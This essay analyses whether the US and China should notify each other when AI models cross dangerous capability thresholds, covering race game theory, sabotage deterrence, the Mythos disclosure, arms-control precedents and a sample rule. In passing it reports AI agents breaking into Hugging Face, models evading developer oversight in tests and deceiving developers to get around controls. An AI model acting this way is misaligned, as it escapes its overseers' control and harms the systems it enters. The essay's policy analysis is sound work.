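The notice could help a thief decide what to steal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. Distillation requires a model's outputs, so outsiders can't readily do it to a model that the company keeps in-house. A thief would have to break in or recruit an employee, and would be more willing to do so after learning what the model could do. The notice would give away less about a company like OpenAI, which Chinese intelligence already knows about, than about a small company that nobody had been watching.

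The rival might also speed up its own work. The usual historical example is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that President Eisenhower had not hurried to launch an American satellite until then. The United States launched its first less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

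Ordinary people seem to react similarly to falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Governments have advisers and much more at stake than these players, but they also have voters or party rivals who dislike losing.

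A state could also send a notice as a boast or a bluff. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. There is reason to doubt this, because by 1965 the Americans had known for four years that they were ahead, and they had built up to more than 1,000 missiles.

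A government would find it harder to bluff about an AI model's hacking ability than about missiles. If its notice included a flaw that the model had found in widely used software, Chinese engineers could check the flaw themselves. A claim that a model was speeding up a company's research would be hard to check.

### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety. It finds that the danger usually rises as the teams learn more about one another, which weakens the case for governments exchanging notices.

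In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

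If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 each know only their own capability, x, each team's best choice is a safety level of x/2. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, so if it wins, there is a 25% chance of disaster.

Now suppose both teams learn everything, and the rival's capability is 1.2. If the leader kept its safety at 0.75, the rival could win by cutting its own to just under 0.45. The leader therefore has to cut too, and it must keep cutting until the rival has nothing to gain by overtaking. The rival needs a safety level of s − Δ to draw level, where s is the leader's safety and Δ is its lead, and it gets (1 − e)s if it loses. These are equal when

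s = Δ/e.

Here that is 0.3/1, so the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 70%. But if the rival's capability had turned out to be only 0.4, the leader could have taken every precaution, and the chance of disaster would have fallen to zero. News about a rival can make the race much safer or much more dangerous, depending on how close the rival is.

The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

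| Enmity, e | Maximum capability, µ | Teams know nothing, even about themselves | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When a government that already knows about its own models also receives notices about its rival's models, it moves from the fourth column towards the fifth. This raises the danger in the first two rows but lowers it in the last, because there the teams dislike each other less and capability matters less than corner-cutting.

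Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the e is now the usual mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

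When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. Knowing each other's capabilities then makes the race safer, mainly because a state that is far behind can see that taking risks is pointless. When small leads are decisive, close rivals cut corners drastically and would be safer not knowing. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, openness made the race safer when m, which measures how decisive small leads are, was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher.

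### Do the United States and China fit?

Some of the two models' assumptions fit the US and China well. The countries are close in AI, with China slightly behind, and Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Enmity is also high among at least some of the people involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", and George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees America's zero-sum thinking as the main problem. In both models, it is better to keep close, hostile rivals uninformed unless luck matters a lot.

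Nobody knows the value of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments will treat a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. In 2023 they warned against hype by citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That reassurance is less convincing now, and Anthropic has since announced that it met its threshold for accelerated research. By the model's logic, openness has probably become more dangerous since 2023.

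Other assumptions in the models also fit this case poorly. Both models have one prize and one winner, but a model that can break into banks doesn't end the competition, since other developers will have something similar within months. Both also compare complete ignorance of a rival's capability with complete knowledge. The American and Chinese governments already know a good deal about each other's capabilities from public tests, products and downloadable models, so one notice about hacking would add little. Companies rather than governments decide most of the precautions. American and Chinese companies also run risky models at the same time, whereas in the basic version of each model only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the risk of disaster, the race became more dangerous regardless of what the states knew.

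In both models, the only useful thing a state can do with the news is change how carefully it races. Their most serious omission for this purpose is any other useful response, such as a Chinese bank patching its software. The models are therefore a poor guide to notices about hacking or biological weapons, where most of the benefit comes from defence. They are a better guide to notices that a company's research is speeding up, because the rival's main choice then is how hard to race.

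*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a country's interest even then. The usual view is that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that this view overestimates what the winner gets and ignores how much one country's racing encourages the other to race. That may be right, but a notice will still do harm if officials in Beijing believe the usual view.

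### The threat of sabotage

A country that learns it is losing could try to stop the leader instead of catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that governments would. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, could dominate every other state, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear weapons. They expect any great power to sabotage the leader's project before this happened, starting with covert hacking and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects sabotage, that should deter them all from seeking dominance.

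They doubt that countries would stop work when a test showed a dangerous capability, because armed forces want these capabilities. Notices raise a similar concern, since a general who reads that an American model can break into networks may think first of getting one. But a notice doesn't require him to give anything up, so it can still be useful when countries would not accept a pause.

Most crossings would also give a rival no reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, single out "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, as the activity that would clearly justify it. A rival would not bomb a data centre because a model there could help a student develop a pathogen, especially when the student might be anywhere in the world. News that a company had fully automated its AI research could give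 a rival a reason to attack.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China can see the other's progress well enough. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project, or they might miss a new algorithm, as when DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage might not delay a project much.

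Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years for that last stage, and that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without a doctrine of sabotage. They want governments to discuss their red lines and verify one another's activities, and a notice would seem to suit that purpose well. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise think that mutual threats of sabotage can be stable only if each side can see much of the other's work.

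Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) explains why each government would want to receive such notices better than it explains why either would send one, because the sender risks the sabotage that the theory predicts. American officials who believe in MAIM have a strong reason to keep quiet about automated research until they have protected the data centres, and Chinese officials who also believe in it will distrust a notice that plays down the progress.

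Two other proposals would make sending notifications less risky. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think it is dangerous for states to believe that the first country to reach human-level AI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that states prepare to withstand the shock. A government that expects to survive being second has less reason to attack the country that is first. It also has more use for a warning, because it can spend the time preparing.

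### What happened after Claude Mythos Preview

The closest real-world test of this is Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public but gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their systems. Because a company announced the news publicly, the case is closer to a public warning than to a private notice between governments.

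Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the US government, but doesn't give the date. Britain's government got access to the model, and its AI Security Institute tested it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Glasswing began with about 50 partners. By July it included 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

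Washington's main public response came later and affected allies as well as rivals. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Allied governments that had welcomed early news of the model may have had reason to reconsider relying on it.

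ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a set of translated Chinese reactions to the announcement, found few people openly doubting what Anthropic said the model could do. Commentators were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. One article aimed at company founders suggested that Anthropic could now collect "protection money" from firms that wanted defending. So Beijing may believe a report of hacking ability without a certificate, at least when a company publishes a detailed account and keeps a valuable product off the market.

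Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC made a more practical complaint. They wrote that Mythos had found flaws in software used by Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies, but that Chinese suppliers could get neither the details nor the fixes and would have to find the flaws themselves. This is somewhat overstated, because anyone can install a published repair to open-source software. But Glasswing's members could start repairs before publication, and until then the Chinese knew only that the flaws existed.

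In June, Li (2026) made the complaint in political terms in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*. Li, an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, argued that an exclusive club was shutting out most of the world and that China's need to develop its own technology had become more urgent. China had wanted to do that for years, so Mythos didn't start a race, but people who wanted to go faster now had a very good argument.

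Chinese officials' alarm became more visible over the summer. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use it for ordinary purposes. According to InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, the officials were drafting sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but planned nothing immediate against Anthropic. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege anyone had used them against China.

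The alarm also helped bring the two governments together. MacCarthy and Schonander call the April announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official AI talks, which led to the incident channel. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) likewise reports that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the danger.

The effect of the disclosure is hard to separate from that of other events. By September the two governments were also quarrelling about distillation and threatening each other with sanctions, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The case also does not show that a private notice would have been received better. Beijing could have received one at most six weeks before the announcement, because Anthropic's staff had been using the model for only that long. Officials could have used those weeks to prepare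 quietly, without having to look tough in public. They could also have kept the news from the banks, which in fact heard it on the same day as everybody else.

The case suggests that the grievance was mostly about the lack of help. Chinese analysts knew that the model was dangerous and that Americans were using it to repair their systems, while they had no such tool. A private notice alone would have left them in the same position. Giving China the model was never likely. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, called the idea "politically radioactive". Sharing details of particular flaws would give away less, and software makers already exchange such details across borders.

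### Four kinds of crossing

The arguments for and against telling a rival have different weights for different dangers.

| Crossing | Do both countries face the danger? | Can the rival defend itself? | What does the notice give away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, especially from terrorists | Partly, and slowly | Little to a state with its own biologists, but possibly a lot if it leaks |
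| Cyberattack | Yes from criminals, but each may also use the ability on the other | Often, given time and details | That the sender has a likely weapon, and perhaps how it works |
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly, by checking its own models and watching its networks | Little about the sender's lead, though it may embarrass the developer |
| AI-accelerated research | Partly, if it ends in loss of control | Hardly, except by racing, theft or sabotage | How far ahead the sender is, and how far ahead it expects to be |

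The clearest common interest is in preventing biological weapons, and Xiao lists biological misuse, along with cyber risks, as a logical place to begin. But Barnett and Scher think such weapons look much easier to make than to defend against, and a country can't roll out a vaccine overnight as it can a software patch. A notice would still let Chinese officials watch for suspicious orders of genetic material and check whether Chinese models gave the same help. The notice would be least risky if it left out which pathogen the testers had used.

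With hacking, by contrast, the defender can do a great deal, but the two governments' interests conflict, because once Chinese banks repair a flaw, American spies can no longer use it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. That seems right for software that both countries use. It is harder to imagine Washington reporting a flaw that exists only in Chinese military systems.

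Loss of control may be the easiest subject for governments to be candid about. A government has little to boast about when a model evades its developer's oversight in a test, and a rival gains little by copying the result. AFP reports that agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that help can come from a rival country, since an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain OpenAI's agents, according to Xiao. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that even a country's allies would have reason for alarm if it risked losing control of a superintelligence. Disclosure would still be awkward, because a government would have to admit that one of its leading companies had built something the company might not be able to control.

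A notice is least useful, and most revealing, when it concerns AI-accelerated research. A Chinese bank can do nothing with the news that an American company's research has doubled its speed, but a Chinese planner can use it to argue for more chips, more spies or an attack on a data centre. The details would help a competitor even more, which is why Anthropic removed them from METR's report. But silence is also risky. If the Chinese government suspects that an American company has automated its research and hears nothing, it may overestimate the company's progress, as the US Air Force overestimated Khrushchev's missile force.

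## How could a workable notification rule be written?

Governments have already written notification rules for missile launches, army exercises and nuclear accidents. The missile and exercise rules cover things a state has planned or can count. The nuclear rule requires a state to judge how dangerous an accident is, and a rule triggered by an AI model's capabilities would require a similar judgment about the model.

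### Missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a six-article agreement on missile launches on 31 May 1988. Each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The messages go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had agreed to set up the year before.

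The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, as published by the U.S. State Department, lets each side withhold a good deal of information. Because submarine positions are closely kept secrets, the side giving notification of a submarine launch need only name a quarter of the ocean, or a particular sea or bay. It also decides how large an impact area to declare. A notification stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. Either side can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice.

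Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption to the 1988 agreement on launch notices since it began. On 28 February 2023, Russia stopped sending any of the notifications required by New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian nuclear forces, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). But Russia said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, and Inside Defense reported that the United States was still sending its own. In 2024, Russia gave notice before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

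More ambitious schemes did worse. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened because of disputes over missile defence, money, liability and tax. The Hague Code of Conduct, which about 150 states have joined, also calls for launch notices, but Russia suspended its notices in 2008 and the United States sent none until 2010. India and Pakistan's launch-notification agreement covers only ballistic missiles, so it didn't apply when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022. India didn't acknowledge the launch for two days.

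China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has refused a formal one with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of giving away intelligence. It did notify Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024, and Alberque and colleagues want the United States and China to build on that step. They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries survive, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail.

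A large training run is quite like a missile launch, since somebody plans it, schedules it and can measure its size. But the planner is usually a company, so its government has to learn of the run before it can notify other governments. Satellites also can't detect what a model has learned to do, whereas American satellites would detect an unannounced Russian missile launch within minutes.

### Soldiers and exercises

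The Vienna Document, which European and North American states first adopted in 1990, extends the Helsinki rule on manoeuvres. According to the OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, its members feared that an army might use a large exercise as cover for a surprise attack. A state must now give notice, normally 42 days ahead, of any exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. It must also allow foreign observers if the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops. A 2012 resolution in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly called for lower notice thresholds.

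These numbers are precise, but governments have still argued about them. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the level at which they would have had to invite observers. Several Western governments thought the real number was several times larger, and some analysts suspected that Russia had divided a big exercise into smaller ones. Armies can also avoid giving advance notice by holding exercises that surprise their own troops, because these are exempt.

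In early 2022 Russian officials denied that the Allied Resolve exercise in Belarus exceeded the Vienna Document's limits, according to The National Interest's *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document*. On 24 February Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus. Western governments had been warning of an invasion for weeks, based mostly on their own intelligence.

A developer could use similar tricks, such as dividing a training run into stages that each stay below a compute threshold, or stopping a hacking test one success short of the number that triggers notification. A rule can forbid both, but someone still has to detect violations.

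### Nuclear accidents

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing to its neighbours until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state.

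The country responsible must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reports what happened, when and where, and then supplies whatever else would help those states limit the harm, such as the probable cause, the weather and its own measurements. It must update this information and answer questions promptly.

Some of this wording would suit AI well. The convention covers accidents at both private and government facilities under a state's jurisdiction. It applies even when a release is only likely, so officials don't have to wait until contamination is found in another country. They can also send more information later, which gives them less excuse for delaying the first message.

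The judgement about significance is harder to borrow. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. French and German scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to endanger anyone there, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to report even if it knew the source. A government could make the same argument under an AI rule that required notice of "significant" capabilities.

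### Rules that wait for harm

A trigger that depends on harm avoids some of this judgement, but the warning may then come too late. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, worked out when an AI incident should go beyond national officials. They began with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an official works through in order:

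1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the system within the scope of the rules?
3. Has something happened that calls for immediate escalation?
4. Is the incident part of a pattern?
5. Has it caused severe harm?
6. Does containing its spread require international help?
7. Will irreversible harm affect other countries?
8. Was it a near miss, or a sign of a danger that nobody has dealt with?

The answers lead to escalation, a milder alert or no action. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real cases. They escalated five, including a hacking campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts, including an exposed database that held 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents. They discarded three, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

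The incident rules in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. The European definition of a serious incident depends on outcomes such as death, serious damage or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt as a result. A developer can see that a thief has copied the weights, but it usually can't see what the thief does with them, so it may never learn that it had a duty to report.

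Under one exception in SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the exception leaves out tests designed to provoke such behaviour, which is where a developer is most likely to see it. Other parts of both laws give officials some information before any harm occurs, such as the risk summaries that companies send to California.

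In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose escalating three kinds of event immediately, without waiting for harm: when a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone steals a dangerous model's weights, and when a developer can no longer confirm that it can shut a system down. They explain that there is little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm. The developer usually sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it, which is a good argument for making reports compulsory.

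These triggers would apply earlier than the laws do, but still later than a rule requiring notice when a model crosses a threshold. If a model breaks into a copy of a corporate network during a test, no one has stolen the model and its developer can still switch it off, so the result would probably lead to an alert at most under the eight criteria. The trial also has limits, because the people who wrote the criteria also made all the judgements. Ten cases can reveal confusing wording, but they can't show how many false alarms a rule would cause.

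### Warning levels

Governments would have more time to prepare if developers reported a model before it became dangerous. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest basing such reports on "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a dangerous one requires. In their example, a burglar needs steady hands to use tools, and must be able to use tools to pick a lock or open a vault. A hacking model might similarly have to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it and move from one computer to the next before it could take over a network alone.

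Pistillo and Stix would group such skills into zones leading towards an agreed red line. When a developer first found one of these skills in an unreleased model, it would tell its national AI safety institute, and the institutes would warn one another. The closer a skill was to the red line, the more tightly the institutes would guard the information. Pistillo and Stix think that even the two weeks European law gives developers to report a high-impact capability after discovering it can be too long.

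The difficulty is choosing skills that indicate danger. Every useful programming assistant can find flaws in code, so a notice about that skill would not help governments tell dangerous models from ordinary ones. Models also do not always learn skills in the expected order, and a model that is poor at each step of a task may still succeed by trying thousands of times.

Another approach is to give the model an easier version of the same task, with a safety buffer of the kind that Davidson and colleagues suggested. The buffer's size should depend on how fast models improve as well as on how much a better set-up might add. If T is the threshold, L the warning time that governments want, d the time in which the ability doubles, and g the possible gain from better elicitation, the warning level is

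T / (2^(L/d) × g).

Suppose the threshold is a hacking task that would take an expert eight hours, and governments want four months' warning. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, and better elicitation might double it again, the warning level is 8 / (2 × 2), or two hours. If the length doubled every two months, the warning level would be one hour. If it doubled every four months but testers used a tight token limit, better elicitation might multiply it by seven, as the British institute's results suggest, and the warning level would fall to 34 minutes. Testing with a generous token limit is therefore the best way to keep the buffer small.

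### An illustrative rule

The rule below is a hypothetical example of how the pieces could fit together. It covers cyberattack and help with biological weapons. It leaves out AI-accelerated research, where a notice would give a rival the most information and the least help. Anyone who thinks such research is the greatest danger will consider this a serious omission. The incident channel would handle cases where a model escapes its developer's control.

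For hacking, the rule uses two sets of 40 tasks. Each task would take an expert about two hours in the first set and about eight hours in the second. Testers switch off the model's safeguards and allow a large token budget. A model crosses the threshold if it can complete at least half of the eight-hour tasks. Completing at least 26 of the 40 counts as good evidence that it can, while 15 to 25 leaves the question in doubt, as in the earlier example of a disputed score.

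| Notice | Trigger | Deadline | Sender and recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training notice | A planned training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, counting all its stages | 24 hours before the run starts | One government's contact office to the other's | Size to the nearest factor of ten, kind of model, expected month of completion |
| Warning notice | 26 of 40 two-hour tasks, or 15 to 25 of 40 eight-hour tasks; for biology, a result that can't rule out a crossing | 14 days after the result | Contact office to contact office, in confidence | The danger, the score and the date of the next test |
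| Crossing notice | 26 of 40 eight-hour tasks, or 48 of 80 after a repeat; for biology, a trial in which the model substantially helps novices | 7 days after confirmation, or 37 days after the first recorded result if that is sooner | Contact office to contact office, with a copy for the recipient's cyber-emergency team or health authority | The danger, tasks, scores, token budget and tools, who has access, and what defenders can do |
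| In-use notice | The same finding about a model that outsiders can already use | 3 days after confirmation, or 10 days after the first recorded result if that is sooner | As for a crossing notice, plus a public warning if anyone can download the model | The same, with the release date, any known misuse and what the developer has done |

Each developer must tell its own government's contact office that a model has crossed the threshold early enough for the office to meet these deadlines. The developer must test every model above the compute line when training ends, before release and every 60 days afterwards. A model without an adequate test counts as having crossed the threshold.

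Like any compute trigger, the training notice misses dangerous models trained with less compute and gives the recipient little to act on.

Warning notices will often turn out to mean little. A model with a true success rate of 30% on the eight-hour tasks would score 15 or more about one time in five. The trigger for biology is also vaguer than the one for hacking, because developers disagree about what it takes to rule out a dangerous capability.

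If a hacking score is doubtful, the testers repeat the test with 40 fresh tasks and add the results together. This makes false crossing notices rare. A model with a true success rate of 45% would trigger one about once in a hundred times, compared with nearly a third of the time if a single score of 50% were enough. The tradeoff is that the rule misses some real crossings. A model with a true rate of 60% would fail to trigger a crossing notice about four times in ten, although the other government would still have received a warning notice.

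The in-use notice has the shortest deadline because attackers can already use the model. But it works only if someone tells the developer what they have found.

### One model under the rule

Suppose a Chinese company is about to train a model called Heron using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two days before training starts, China's contact office tells its American counterpart that a general-purpose model of between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP should be finished in about four months. The Americans file the message and take no other action.

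On day 90, a saved version of Heron completes 29 of the two-hour tasks, so the warning notice is due by day 104. American officials now have a reason to ask their country's banks whether their software updates are overdue, but no reason to tell the banks why they are asking.

Training ends on day 120. Ten days later the company tests Heron on the eight-hour tasks, and it completes 23 of 40. A Chinese government laboratory runs the repeat test and reports on day 150 that Heron completed 28 of 40. The company objects that the laboratory chose easier tasks and asks for a third test.

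The two results may not conflict at all. They differ by 12.5 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so chance could easily explain it. Together they give 51 of 80, which is above the 48 needed. The rule allows only one repeat, because a company that could keep testing might eventually bring the total down. China has to send the crossing notice by day 157, and it could read:

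> A model trained in China has reached the agreed level for cyberattack. It completed 51 of 80 eight-hour tasks, with safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per task. Its developer disputes the choice of tasks in the second test. Only the developer and one government laboratory have access to the model, and we know of no use outside testing. We will write again before any release, or within 30 days.

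An American official who had never seen Heron could act on this message. She would know that the danger was hacking, roughly how strong the evidence was, and that there was still some time. She couldn't tell whether the Chinese laboratory had tried hard, or whether Heron had already broken into something that the message didn't mention.

The company publishes Heron's weights on day 180. It had used written questions to test whether the model could help with biological weapons, and had found nothing to report. On day 270, researchers at a university in another country train Heron a little further on laboratory manuals. Novices coached by the model then do far better than other novices at a difficult but harmless procedure. The company records the researchers' message on day 275.

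China can't organise its own trial with novices in ten days, so it sends the in-use notice on day 285 and marks the finding as unconfirmed. By then people have been able to download Heron for 105 days. American officials can ask companies that make genetic material to check their orders more carefully and ask websites to stop hosting the modified version, but plenty of copies will remain. If written questions count as an adequate biology test under the rule, China has complied with every clause.

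### What a message may leave out

China's message about Heron leaves out the company's name, how it trained the model, the prompts, and the software that helped the model plan its attacks. None of these would help an American bank. The United States could still narrow down which company it was, since only a few in either country can train such a model.

Details of particular software flaws are more useful, and more dangerous. They should usually go to the software's maker, who can repair the flaws for everyone. A notice about biology should leave out both the pathogen and the steps. Pistillo and Stix point to the "tearlines" in American intelligence reports. Below a tearline, the writer repeats the useful substance without the secret sources and methods. If a company wrote its test report this way from the start, officials wouldn't have to spend the seven days arguing over what to remove.

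Both countries' laws would still hinder notification. American export rules restrict technology for breaking into computers, with exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. It is unclear whether those exemptions would cover a description of how testers got a model to hack. It can also be a crime for American officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. In China, rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and forbid anyone to share details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. A list of permitted contents cleared in advance by both governments would solve most of these problems, but it would also give cautious lawyers grounds to refuse anything not on the list, however urgent.

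The two governments could promise to use notices only for defence. The promise would be worth making because it would give the recipient's cyber-emergency team grounds for seeing them. But spies will read the notices too, so the sender should write them with that in mind.

### Voluntary or binding?

In the precedents, whether a rule is legally binding seems to matter less than whether both sides still want the notices and whether the rule is narrow enough that sending one is little trouble. The 1988 launch agreement is legally binding and has held, but India and Pakistan each complain that the other has failed to give notice of some launches under their own agreement. The Vienna Document is only a political commitment, yet governments followed it routinely for years before the worst disputes.

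A government can't share information it doesn't have, and American developers can withdraw from voluntary testing. The most practical arrangement may be a political commitment between the United States and China, combined with a legal duty on each country's developers to report to their own government. This wouldn't require the Senate to ratify a treaty, but Congress would still have to pass a law, and either government could quickly abandon the arrangement. A clause requiring 12 months' notice, as in the 1988 agreement, would make leaving a more deliberate decision, but it couldn't stop a government from staying in and sending nothing.

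### False alarms and too many notices

Even a careful rule will produce mistaken notices, so a sender should be able to withdraw one. The recipient should be able to ask questions and get an answer within, say, three days. The nuclear convention includes a similar duty to respond. A government could use its questions to seek secrets, so the rule would have to limit them to the permitted contents of a notice. A government could also withdraw a correct notice under pressure from a company. If it had to give the new test result along with the withdrawal, the recipient could judge whether the withdrawal was justified.

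Too many accurate notices could do as much harm as a few false ones. Suppose each country has 30 models above the compute line in a year and tests each for two dangers every 60 days. Each country would then produce about 360 results a year. If one in five triggered a warning, the other government would receive 72 notices, more than one a week. Allowing only one notice for each model and danger would prevent repeats. Once three of a country's models had reached the same level, the country could report later models in a monthly list.

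An important model could be overlooked if it is just one entry on the list. The first publicly downloadable model at each level should therefore always get its own notice, as should any model that does much better than earlier ones. Officials would have to decide what "much better" means, so the rule would still involve some judgement.

### Military models

Neither government is likely to report what its armed forces' own models can do. The launch agreement covers weapons, but notice of a missile test reveals little that the other side's satellites wouldn't detect anyway. The nuclear convention is a closer guide. It lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, said they would.

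Gomez and colleagues would not exempt military systems, so that officials can see every incident that might cause severe harm. Yet to illustrate how an exemption would work, they discarded the one military case among their ten, which concerned Israeli software for choosing targets. They also accept that defence officials would handle such incidents through their own channels.

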